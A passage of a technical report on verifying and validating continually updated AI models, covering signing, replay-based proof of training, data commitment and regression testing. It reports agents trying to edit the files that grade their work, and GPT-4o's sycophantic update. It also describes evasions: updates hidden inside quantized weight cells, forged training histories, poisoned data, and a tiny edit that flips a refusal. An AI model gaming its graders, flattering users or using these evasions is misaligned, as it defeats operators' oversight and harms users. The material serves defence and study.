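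The operator can avoid merging an adapter into the base model. The server instead loads the two as separate files, and the digest covers a short manifest that lists both.

### Storage and signing over 90 days

These figures for the example include the day 0 baseline and use the 500 MB per second that *AI Supply Chain Security* assumes for hashing:

| Method | Storage | Hashing | Signatures | Longest time without a signature |
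|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy every day | 1.26 TB | 42 minutes | 90 | None |
| New 100 MB adapter every day | 9 GB, plus 14 GB for the base model | About 46 seconds | 90 | None |
| Full copy every week | 196 GB | About 6.5 minutes | 13, plus the baseline | Up to a week |

Computing time hardly matters here, since 42 minutes over 90 days is 28 seconds a night. Storage matters more. To save space, an operator could keep full copies of only the last seven versions, which take 98 GB, and just the signed records of earlier ones. Investigators could then confirm which model ran on day 12, but they could no longer examine it.

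Weekly signing leaves 76 of the 89 updated states without their own signature. For a model of this size, it saves about 36 minutes of hashing, which is too little to justify the missing signatures.

Adapters save the most when each night's adapter replaces the previous one, because a server then needs only the base model and the latest adapter. If the adapters build on one another, the server needs all 89 by the end of the cycle. Delta-signing also saves little with the nightly fine-tuning assumed so far, because the bitwise difference between two nightly versions of the model is another 14 GB file before compression.

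A signature can be much larger than a very small update. Campbell's hybrid signature bundle takes 11.8 KB, which is about 0.01% of the size of a 100 MB adapter but 59 times the size of a 200-byte note in an agent's memory. The operator can instead collect each hour's notes in a Merkle tree and sign only the root, which takes 24 bundles a day however many notes the agent writes. Each note then has a proof of inclusion.

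### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Some updates never appear in the model file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such updates to models that publishers have compressed to four bits per weight. The file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale that turns codes back into numbers. Many different numbers round to the same code. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.30. The researchers call this range a cell and add new knowledge by changing weights within it. Moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.33 affects the model's answers, but the new value still rounds to the original code.

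The served weights are

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s · BAᵀ)

where Ŵ contains the released weights and M the distance from each weight to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small safety margin. A and B are small trained matrices, s is a constant, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training cannot push a weight out of its cell.

On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into the weights. For the three largest models, the researchers had not checked whether the facts were already in the weights. In a 27-billion-parameter model that they compressed themselves, all 24 billion weights subject to the limit returned to their original codes. The update was stored in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB, compared with 12.2 GB for the released codes. The guarantee failed in two long test sequences,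 where one weight in 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

Liu and colleagues distinguish minor from major versions. A minor version adds an update file without changing the release, so the operator can withdraw it by discarding that file. Each minor version uses up some of the space in the cells. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each new task typically left 78% to 85% of the space that was available before it. At 80%, only about 1% would remain after 20 updates, so a model that learns every night could run out within weeks, although smaller updates may use less.

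The operator then issues a major version by rounding the updated weights to new codes, which restores the space. The rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes, depending on the training method. Five such roundings lowered average accuracy on four standard tests by 0.8 points. A major version is a new file, so it needs a new signed baseline.

A minor version can still change a model's behaviour. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 8.2 points after the first of six tasks, even though every weight still mapped to the same code as in the release. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the validation of the release carries over to the updated model.

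A checker that rounds the served weights and compares the codes with the release would therefore report a match whether there was no update, an approved update, or an update that an intruder wrote inside the cells. The operator has to treat the update file as a separate artifact. Its delta record would give the released file as the parent and the update file as the delta, and the deployment manifest would list both files. Comparing the codes can still show that an update stayed within its bounds.

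For now, the method is hard to use in production because the researchers expanded the served weights to 16 or 32 bits for their experiments and have not built a way to run an updated model as efficiently as a 4-bit one.

### Why an automatic signature is not approval

The example model's nightly job signs whatever it produces, including a model trained on poisoned data, so the signature shows where an update came from but not that anyone reviewed it. Re-signing the whole model doesn't help, because that covers more bytes without adding a reviewer.

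Operators can require more than the job's own signature:

| Arrangement | What an intruder must control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The training job signs alone | The job | Nobody checks the update |
| A separate service signs after checking written rules | The signing service, or a way to satisfy its rules | The rules miss harm that nobody foresaw |
| Two people approve each update | Both people's accounts, or the evidence they rely on | Routine approvals become careless |
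| Three parties hold shares of one key, and any two can sign | Two of the three shares | The shares add little if all the holders trust the same report |

Two-person approval works well for rare decisions, but one cycle of the example would require 178 approvals, or about 30 hours of work at ten minutes each. After a few weeks of harmless updates, the approvers may stop reading what they approve. Their approval is useful only if they see evidence from outside the training job, such as the list of data sources and results from a separate test machine.

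Threshold signing splits a private key into shares, and a minimum number of holders must cooperate to produce a signature. No holder needs the complete key. In many schemes the result is one ordinary signature, so verifiers need no new software, but they can't tell which holders took part. Two separate signatures show who signed, which makes them better evidence in an investigation.

The holders must also be independent of one another. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of controlling each of three signing machines at some time during a cycle. If the chances are independent, the probability that the intruder controls at least two machines is about 0.7%. If one administrator account opens all three, the probability is at least the chance that somebody steals that account. If all three automatically sign every request from the training job, an intruder needs to control only that job to get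 an update signed.

Combining human and automated signatures seems best for the example. On day 0, two assessors sign a policy that lists the permitted training job, data sources and limits. Each night, the job signs its update, and a service under different administrators checks the update against the policy before adding a second signature. Any update outside the policy waits until two people approve it. The "approver" field in the nightly record should name the policy and its signers, because naming an engineer who did not review the update would make the record false.

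The servers should reject any update that lacks either signature, and the service can send the verifier the new reference values for hardware attestation at the same time. These measures don't prevent harm that the policy doesn't cover, so the operator may also want to limit what an updated model can do.

### Separating what an agent learns from what it may do

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, propose such a limit for AI agents. They put an agent's task, its forbidden actions and the highest authority its operator has granted into a fixed document S. The digest H(S) serves as the agent's identity, and the system recomputes it every time the agent starts. The weights, memory, skills and tool versions stay outside the document, so the agent can keep learning without changing the digest.

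Every action passes through a gate that the agent cannot modify. The gate estimates an action's effects, such as writing to a test file or reading a password, and compares them with the authority in S. It ignores the names the agent gives its actions. The gate also checks combinations of actions, so it can stop an agent from sending out a secret even if the agent has permission to read the secret and to use the network.

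To extend the agent's authority, the operator must sign the old digest, the old and new documents, the reason, the time and a nonce. Restricting that authority requires no signature, but it still changes the document and hence its digest, so a verifier that accepts only digests signed by the operator would reject a legitimately restricted agent. A faulty agent could also restrict itself until it is useless, and only the operator could reverse that.

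Qin and colleagues prove that, over n checks by the gate,

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The terms are, in order, the probabilities that the gate underestimates an action's effects, that somebody bypasses the gate, and that somebody substitutes another document with the same digest. The formula does not include what the agent has learned. The proof assumes that the learning process cannot write to the document, the gate or the store of signatures, so the result depends on how well the operator protects these.

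In the experiments, two small open models had to repair software while the system kept telling them that their code still failed. Without the gate, Mistral tried to change the files that graded its work in 27% of runs, and Qwen in 31%. On its hardest task, each model tried this in all 12 runs. With the gate, no such change went through. Qwen solved one task honestly in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it, but on the hardest tasks neither model found a real solution with or without the gate.

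The researchers also attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions. A filter based on names let 75% of them through, and one that searched for suspicious text let 50% through. Resolving file paths before the action reduced this to 25%, and adding monitoring of the files the program opened as it ran reduced it to zero. They chose the attacks themselves, so the zero is not a failure rate for attacks they didn't think of. They acknowledge that no method can decide the effects of every program, and that their guarantee holds only where the gate can judge effects reliably.

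The digest covers only the agent's permissions, so by design it stays the same if an intruder replaces the weights with a poisoned copy. It therefore does less than Qin and colleagues suggest to show whether the agent in service is still the one the operator certified. The operator still needs a delta record for the weights and a log for the memory.

The gate may then stop the poisoned agent from reading a password or changing its own tests, but it would not stop a medical chatbot from recommending the wrong dose, because the chatbot has permission to give answers.

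## Checking that an update came from the approved data and training run

Suppose that on day 41 an intruder gains access to the machine that prepares the example model's training data and adds 300 documents to the folder the nightly job reads. The job runs the approved program with the approved settings, writes new weights and signs them. The second signing service finds no policy violation and signs them too. Every server accepts the update because both signatures are genuine.

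The delta record for that night refers to a list of training data. If the job listed everything it read, anyone who checks the list can find the 300 poisoned documents. But an intruder who also controls the job can train on the poisoned documents and list only the approved ones. To detect this, someone has to test whether the listed data and program produce the signed weights.

### What to record for each run

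The most direct test is to repeat the training, which requires a record of everything that affected the result. At each training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. An algorithm called the optimiser then changes the weights. It often keeps two running averages for every weight, and these affect all later steps.

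| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and optimiser state | The same weights with empty averages would take different first steps |
| Digest of every training document | A different document gives a different gradient |
| Order of the batches | Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left |
| Digests of the training program and its libraries, and the GPU type | They affect how the computer rounds its sums |
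| Settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | The same gradient can produce a large or a small change |
| Random seeds | They fix the random choices made during training |
| Intermediate states | A verifier can repeat part of the run instead of all of it |

Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing some or all of the following at every step: the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimiser state, the settings, the error, the seeds and the batch. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks and say that a scalable solution needs further research.

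If training keeps each weight and its two averages at 32 bits, the example model's training state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB. Saving the state after each of a night's 1,000 steps would take 84 TB, or about 7.5 PB (7,500 TB) over the 89 updates of a cycle. Saving it every 100 steps would take 0.84 TB a night, or 75 TB per cycle. Adapters need much less storage. A 100 MB adapter has about 50 million parameters, so its training state is 0.6 GB, and saving it after each of 1,000 steps takes 0.6 TB.

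C2PA is an industry group best known for its standard on the origin of media files. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats each intermediate checkpoint as a separate asset whose record names the previous checkpoint and the training dataset. It also accepts a record of the final model alone if the developer has no intermediate checkpoints or will never release a version built from them. That is enough to trace a model's ancestry, but it doesn't allow a partial replay.

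### Committing to the data before training

If the data list is written after training, a dishonest trainer can adapt it to fit the result. The operator should therefore commit to the list by publishing its digest before the first training step.

For data that arrives as a stream, C2PA suggests a separate signed file that points to each chunk and contains its digest. C2PA warns that somebody can poison a model just by changing the order of the data, but its guidance doesn't include a step for committing to the data before training. One of its sample manifests uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers can produce two files with the same digest. A dishonest trainer could commit to one such file and train on the other, so an operator should use SHA-256.

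Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the order of the data to its content. The trainer hashes every document d₁ to dₐ and computes the random seed

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

where r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. A public algorithm then turns s into the order of training. Changing one bit of one document produces an unrelated order, so nobody can design a document for a particular place in the sequence. The method extends to a series of datasets, with a new seed for each, which suits the example:

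1. At 1 a.m., the collection program closes the night's dataset and hashes each document.
2. It enters a digest of the list in a transparency log.
3. The training job computes the seed from the listed digests and shuffles the documents accordingly.
4. Training starts.

If data keeps arriving during the run, the program can close and log one chunk at a time, always before the first step that uses it. Each chunk must be large enough that an attacker can't try every order, since ten documents have only 3.6 million. The trainer can also try about 4.3 billion values of r to find a convenient order. The operator could prevent this by taking r from the log's next signed state, which is still unknown when the dataset closes.

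Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, where the data is unknown in advance. But an operator who collects user reactions in hourly batches could perhaps still commit to each batch before training on it.

### Replaying part of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed replay as a way to settle who trained a model and to check work done by untrusted machines. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs the data, settings and digests for the steps in between. A verifier loads the saved weights Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and obtains its own version, W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

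d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance.

The example run has ten segments of 100 steps each. If the intruder trained on unlisted documents in one segment and the verifier replays three at random, the verifier has a 30% chance of picking the falsified one. With two falsified segments, the chance of picking at least one is 53%, and with three it is 71%. An intruder who falsifies one segment every night has a 96% chance of being caught within nine nights, assuming that replaying a falsified segment always exposes it.

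Replaying three segments takes 30% of the night's training compute. The operator can replay them on separate machines at the same time, so the check delays the update by about a tenth of the training time on similar hardware. Shorter segments would reduce the rounding differences that build up within each segment, but would require more storage. They would not make the verifier more likely to catch a single falsified step, because it would still repeat only 30% of the steps.

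The training job must log the digests of all ten saved states before anybody chooses the segments. Otherwise an intruder could run the chosen segments honestly and invent the rest.

Two further checks take minutes and should happen every night. The first state of the run must match the last state of the previous night, and the final weights, rounded to 16 bits, must hash to the digest in the signed delta record. Without the second check, somebody could train honestly and sign a different model.

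Jia and colleagues also require a separate proof for the starting weights, and that proof may depend on an earlier one. The chance that an honest chain of proofs passes is the product of the chances that each proof passes. If each night's honest run has a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance that all 89 pass is about 91%.

### Why an honest replay may not match

The order of additions affects the result of training, as it does when merging an adapter. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why GPUs change this order. Types of GPU differ in how many computing units they have and how they divide a calculation among them, and delays in fetching data from memory affect which part finishes first. Each resulting difference is tiny, but every later training step builds on it.

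Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from different starting points. Replaying single steps gave an error of 0.001. Replaying all 78,000 steps in one go gave 0.955, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as a separately trained one. The deterministic settings of PyTorch, a common training library, reduced this to 0.569 but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings produced no such reduction on a larger classifier.

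The operator can limit the problem by replaying on the same GPU type with the same software. Before setting δ, it should run several honest segments twice and measure how far apart the results are.

### How a forger uses the tolerance

The first published attack, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), used altered training data to make invented checkpoints pass verification. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one version of this attack to work, and found that another depended on a long interval between checkpoints, which the verifier can refuse. They then built two attacks that needed less computation.

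In the infinitesimal update attack, the forger invents a training history for a finished model. They draw a straight line from some initial weights to the final ones, save points along it that are closer together than δ, and record a learning rate near zero. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up within δ of the next saved point, even if the logged data is random. The attack worked even when the verifier checked every segment, and creating each false update took less computation than running the model once on a batch.

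The other attack exploits how the verifier chooses which segments to check. To save time, Jia and colleagues' verifier replays only the largest weight changes in each epoch, a full pass through the data. Fang and colleagues' forger produces five large, genuine changes per epoch and invents the rest, so a verifier that checks the five largest never replays an invented one.

The example operator has an advantage over a court that must judge a stranger's model, because its signed policy can set the learning rate in advance. The verifier would then reject a record with a rate near zero before replaying any training. If the verifier picks the segments to replay at random, after the job has logged its states, a forger cannot steer it to prepared segments.

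Fang and colleagues also tried a tolerance that shrinks with the weight change. The verifier accepts a segment only if the difference between the recorded and replayed changes is smaller than both changes. Suppose the recorded change has size 0.005, the replayed one 0.0001, and the fixed tolerance is 0.008. The difference is about 0.005, so the segment passes under the fixed tolerance but fails under the new rule, which sets the limit at 0.0001. The new rule stopped all the attacks they knew of, but they could not show that it is the best possible rule, and finding the best rule remains an open problem.

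Any tolerance still leaves room for a targeted edit. Suppose ordinary rounding differences move every weight by about 0.00001. An intruder who changes only 0.02% of the weights, the share that Fogel and colleagues' backdoor altered, can move each of those by 0.0007, or 70 times as far. This adds no more to the overall distance than rounding does. The verifier should therefore also check the largest change in any single weight or layer.

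A forger can also use the replay tolerance to hide training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted? (2023)* describes how to replace logged training examples with others while keeping the weight updates almost identical. An employee who wants to remove an unlicensed dataset from the record could use this method to write a false log that passes replay. A commitment made before training blocks this, because the employee would have to choose the substitutes before knowing the weights they must fit.

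### Testing for the listed data

Choi and colleagues designed a cheaper check on every segment, for use alongside replay. Their "proof of training data" relies on a model's tendency to remember recent examples. For a document x and weights W, they define

M(x, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on x

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.0 and the loss on x is 2.8, M is 0.2. M typically jumps at the first checkpoint after training on x and then declines slowly. A verifier can sample 1% of the documents listed for each segment and look for that jump.

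In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the test detected checkpoints on a straight line between two models, histories joined from two separate runs, and segments that had skipped some of their listed data. The new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier retrains. The pattern became clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate falls. Nightly fine-tuning often uses low learning rates too, so the example operator would have to check whether the jump is visible.

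The test cannot find unlisted documents, because the verifier has no copy of them to test. Retraining the affected segment revealed additions of 5% when the data came from a different source, or 50% when it came from the same one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic research cited by Banerjee and Aarne found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At the average length they give, 250 documents contain about 290,000 tokens, fewer than Choi and colleagues' run processed in one of its 18,000 training steps.

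### Making the replay exact

If an honest replay gives identical weights, the verifier can compare digests without allowing for small differences. Training on even one unlisted document then almost always causes a mismatch, provided the verifier replays the segment that used it.

Srivastava and colleagues make the auditor's results match the trainer's by calculating at higher precision than the model needs and rounding after each operation. Rounding usually removes the differences between GPUs, but not always. Suppose both parties round to two decimals, and the trainer's GPU gives 1.23501 where the auditor's gives 1.23499. The trainer's value rounds to 1.24 and the auditor's to 1.23, so the trainer logs "up" and the auditor copies that choice to get 1.24 as well. The trainer logs only the choices made close to a rounding boundary, because copying other choices can create mismatches. If the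 values are 1.24001 and 1.23999, for example, both round to 1.24, but copying the trainer's "down" would give the auditor 1.23.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights in both full training and fine-tuning. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, a sixtieth of the example's size. The auditor repeats the whole run and stores digests of its saved states in a Merkle tree. If the root differs from the trainer's, the two parties search their trees for the first state that differs. With 1,000 saved states, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge needs to repeat only the disputed part of the run.

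Another approach fixes the order of the arithmetic. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library of operations that produce the same bits on different hardware, and a similar procedure for settling disputes. At least two servers must run the same training, so the total compute at least doubles. *Verde* puts it at less than ten times the original amount.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model that its developers say they trained this way from the first step to the last. They published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a program that repeats any step on ordinary processors, Apple chips or consumer GPUs. If the claim holds up, Jia and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can reproduce a full training run is out of date. However, the main matrix calculations ran several times slower than in standard PyTorch, and RepOps is proprietary.

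Exact replay could also reduce storage. The example operator could keep one full state per night and only the digests of the others, which would cut the total from 0.84 TB to 84 GB. But to check the eighth segment, the verifier would first have to repeat the seven before it.

### Proofs without a replay

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a given program turned committed data into given weights. The verifier doesn't repeat the training and learns nothing else about the data or the weights. Replaying the training doesn't keep them private, because an outside verifier needs the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the replay on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

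The difficulty is that the proof is slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs on VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than the example model. At 22 minutes per step, 1,000 steps would take about 15 days. To finish proving each night's run before the next one starts, the operator would have to prove each step in about 86 seconds.

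| Method | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replay within a tolerance | Retraining of the chosen segments, plus storage for saved states | Small forgeries fit inside the tolerance |
| Memorisation tests by Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training compute | They miss unlisted documents |
| Logged rounding by Srivastava and colleagues | A complete second run, at higher precision | Tested only up to 117 million parameters |
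| *Verde* | 2 to 10 times the original cost in total | At least one server must be honest |
| *OPEN-1B* | Matrix calculations several times slower | The trainer must use special software from the start |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 22 minutes per batch of 16 on a small model | Far too slow for nightly updates |

Training inside a confidential machine would add less overhead for the example operator than replaying three segments, and it would cover the whole run. Asad and Grunseid found an overhead of 10% to 13%. The measured program would have to hash the data it reads and include the digests in the signed evidence. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a client loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Occasionally replaying a segment on a separate machine would give the operator a second check that doesn't depend on the key.

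### What a perfect replay leaves open

In the day 41 case, if the intruder adds the 300 documents before the dataset closes, the commitment includes them, the job trains on them, and a replay reproduces the weights exactly. An altered training program also passes the replay if the verifier runs the recorded version. The verifier must therefore compare the program's digest with the approved one before starting the replay.

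The operator can extend the replay to data preparation by keeping a snapshot of the raw input and running the approved filtering and deduplication programs on it again. This would reveal documents that somebody added after those steps, or an unannounced change to a filter. It wouldn't detect poisoned data that was already in the raw input.

Filters catch only some poisoned data. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and a filter removes 99% of malicious ones, an attacker can still plant it by supplying 25,000. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the training data. They recommend planting known malicious samples that a filter should catch, to check whether somebody has weakened it.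 The operator must keep any samples that get through out of the training run.

If someone identifies a poisoned document, the operator can then search all 89 committed lists for its digest to find the first night it was used. The search would miss a copy with even one changed character, because that copy would have a different digest.

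## Deciding when an update needs new validation

By day 60, the example model can have a valid signature, a complete delta record and a training run that a verifier has replayed. This evidence shows that the approved process produced the update, but not that the day 0 assessment still describes the model, because the assessors never saw the day 60 weights.

If a formal assessment takes two weeks, the operator can't repeat it for every nightly update. The operator needs a rule for which updates may go into service under the old assessment and which must wait for a new one. The rule can depend on how much the weights changed, how the updated model performs in tests, or the kind of change. Each criterion misses some changes that matter, so the operator should hold an update if any one of them raises concern.

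### The size of a weight change

Campbell's rule for choosing a signing mode already uses the L2 norm. For an update Δ that changes n weights by Δ₁ to Δₙ, it is

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

Moving one weight by 0.03 and another by 0.04 gives a norm of 0.05. If the operator sets the limit at 1, an update that moves all 7 billion weights equally reaches it when each weight moves by about 0.000012.

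A far smaller change can alter an important answer. To choose the next token, a language model calculates a score for each candidate from an internal vector h and that token's output weights. If an update adds Δ to those weights, the score changes by

Δ · h = ‖Δ‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δ and h. Suppose that after a dangerous request the token "Sorry" scores 2.0 and "Sure" scores 1.5, and that h has length 100. Adding a vector of length 0.01 in the direction of h to the weights for "Sure" raises its score to 2.5. The model's most likely reply now begins with "Sure", although the weights moved by only a hundredth of the limit. An edit to the system prompt, like the one to Grok's, doesn't move the weights at all.

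A harmless change can also exceed the limit. For example, swapping two units along with their connections has no real effect on a model's answers, but in a common 7-billion-parameter design it changes about 24,600 weights. If the weights vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the norm of that change is about 4.4, more than four times the limit.

Experiments with In-Cell Learning, the method that hides updates inside the rounding of a compressed model, show the same weak link between an update's size and its effect. When Liu and colleagues rounded updated weights to new codes, a version with 1.2% of its codes changed lost as much accuracy as one with 34.6% changed.

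An update can badly damage a model even when every weight stays within its permitted range. Liu and colleagues took an update from a failed training run and moved every weight back inside its range. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of about 2.1 million, compared with 11 to 29 for the released model, depending on the text. Random changes at a quarter of the permitted size raised perplexity only from 11.34 to 11.39.

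The norm of an update is still worth calculating, because a program can do it while hashing the files. If routine updates have norms between 0.6 and 0.8 and a new one has a norm of 5, someone should find out why before the model goes into service.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose every update measures 0.9 of the limit, so none of them triggers a new validation. After 90 updates (the 89 in a cycle and one more on the day of the next validation), the total distance depends on the directions in which they moved the weights:

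‖Δ₁ + … + Δₙ‖² = Σ ‖Δᵢ‖² + 2 Σ Δᵢ · Δⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of updates.

| How the updates relate | Distance from day 0, in limits |
|---|---|
| All point in the same direction | 90 × 0.9 = 81 |
| Each pair has a cosine of 0.1 | About 27 |
| They are independent, so the pairs roughly cancel out | √90 × 0.9, or about 8.5 |
| Each reverses the one before | 0 |

Nightly updates probably fall between independent and aligned, because they come from training on similar data from the same sources. An intruder can also split a large change into small ones in the same direction.

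The operator therefore has to measure the distance from the last validated state, ‖Wₜ − W₀‖, as well as the size of each update. Under Campbell's rule, distance is measured from the last signed checkpoint, so it resets every night for a model signed nightly. To measure from day 0, the operator should keep a copy of the day 0 weights for the whole cycle.

The limit on total distance also determines how often the model needs validation. If the total limit is three times the nightly limit, aligned updates would cross it on night 4 and independent updates on night 12. The operator needs a total limit of at least 8.5 to complete a 90-day cycle with independent updates of this size. If the assessors won't accept a model that far from the one they tested, the cycle is too long.

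### A fixed set of tests

Software engineers call a set of tests that they repeat after every change a regression suite. For the example model, it could contain:

- 2,000 ordinary tasks with known answers;
- 500 dangerous requests that the model should refuse;
- 500 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which it should answer;
- conversations in which the user states something false and wants agreement;
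- every failure that staff or users have reported before.

The operator should run the suite on the complete deployment, including the system prompt and safety filters, and compare the results with those from day 0. If the operator compares them only with the previous night's results and allows a drop of one point, a model that loses 0.2 points a night will pass every time and be 18 points worse after 90 nightly updates.

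Passing the suite gives limited assurance about rare failures. If the model refuses all 500 dangerous requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If users send 1,000 such requests a day, as many as six could succeed each day. As with daily tests by outsiders, the operator must also set the limits so that 90 rounds of testing don't produce frequent false alarms.

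The tests must stay out of the training data, which takes care when a model learns from its own conversations. The operator can run them on a separate machine whose logs the nightly training job can't read, and replace a hidden part of the suite in each cycle. The baseline should include a digest of the suite, since an intruder could otherwise delete, unnoticed, the tests that a changed model would fail.

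A falling training error cannot replace these tests. Liu and colleagues taught a model eight Python libraries one at a time. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on libraries where the model had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on one where it had started at 31.1%, even though the training error fell normally there too.

### What repeated updates do to a model

Liu and colleagues also found that after five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned in the first. When each update also included training on a sample of the earlier material, the model retained 84.8%.

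On an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers combined this rehearsal with periodic rounding to new codes. In two runs of six updates each, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task, but it became worse at learning new material. Its recall of that material immediately after training fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other. A regression suite that covers only older material would have missed this decline.

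General abilities declined unevenly over a cycle of six updates. Accuracy fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three standard tests and by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. Most of the HellaSwag drop came with the first update. An operator that tests thoroughly only once a week should therefore run the first thorough test the night after validation, when a new kind of training first affects the model.

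These experiments cover knowledge, reasoning and text prediction. They don't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, so an operator can't use them to estimate how long safety training lasts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety and that errors can persist through updates. The example operator should therefore track refusals separately from accuracy and keep the nightly results, which would give it its own evidence after a few cycles.

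### Releasing an update to a few users first

Some faults appear only when real users use the model. In a staged release, the operator sends the update to a small random group first and keeps everyone else on the previous version for comparison. The update to the example model could go to 1% of users for two hours, 10% for the next six, and then everyone.

The operator should set the rollback limits before the release, so that staff don't have to debate them during an incident. Suppose 20,000 requests reach the updated model in the first stage and users normally complain about 0.5% of answers. The operator expects about 100 complaints, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 140. If the count passes 140, the system automatically returns the test group to the previous signed version and holds the update. An update that doubles the complaint rate would produce about 200 complaints and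 exceed the limit.

Other limits could cover refusals, answers blocked by the safety filters and crashes. Rolling back to the previous version isn't always safe, because a slow decline affects that version almost as much, so the operator should also keep the day 0 model ready to load.

Small rollout stages can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20,000 requests. Nightly updates also leave only hours for each stage, which is too short to detect harm that builds up over a week of conversations.

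### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

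The combined model went through several checks before its release:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements didn't show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the other checks |
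| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users |

The user trial was also weak because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new training rewarded the same ratings. A model that learned to please users would therefore do well in the trial, even though pleasing them was what made it harmful. An operator should base at least some rollback limits on measurements that the training doesn't reward, such as reviewers' judgements of a random sample of conversations.

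OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Checks on files and signatures would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had authorised the update. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it can't measure them precisely, and will add tests for sycophancy. It hadn't announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good reason not to let the team that made a change decide alone that it is minor.

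### Judging the kind of change

The operator can also decide in advance how to treat each kind of change, before anyone knows its size or test results.

| Kind of change | Response |
|---|---|
| Nightly training on approved sources with approved settings | Regression suite and staged release |
| Corrected spelling in the system prompt | Regression suite |
| New data source | New tests of the abilities it could affect |
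| New reward signal | New assessment of the model's behaviour |
| New tokenizer or base model | Full validation |
| New purpose, or permission to use new tools | Full validation |

This rule would have flagged the user ratings in the GPT-4o update as a new reward signal, regardless of the test results. But it works only if somebody describes the change correctly. If an intruder adds 300 poisoned documents to an approved folder, the update still counts as routine training. When several changes arrive together, the operator should apply the strictest response to the whole update and test the combined model, because testing each change separately can miss how they interact.

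### Approving a range of changes in advance

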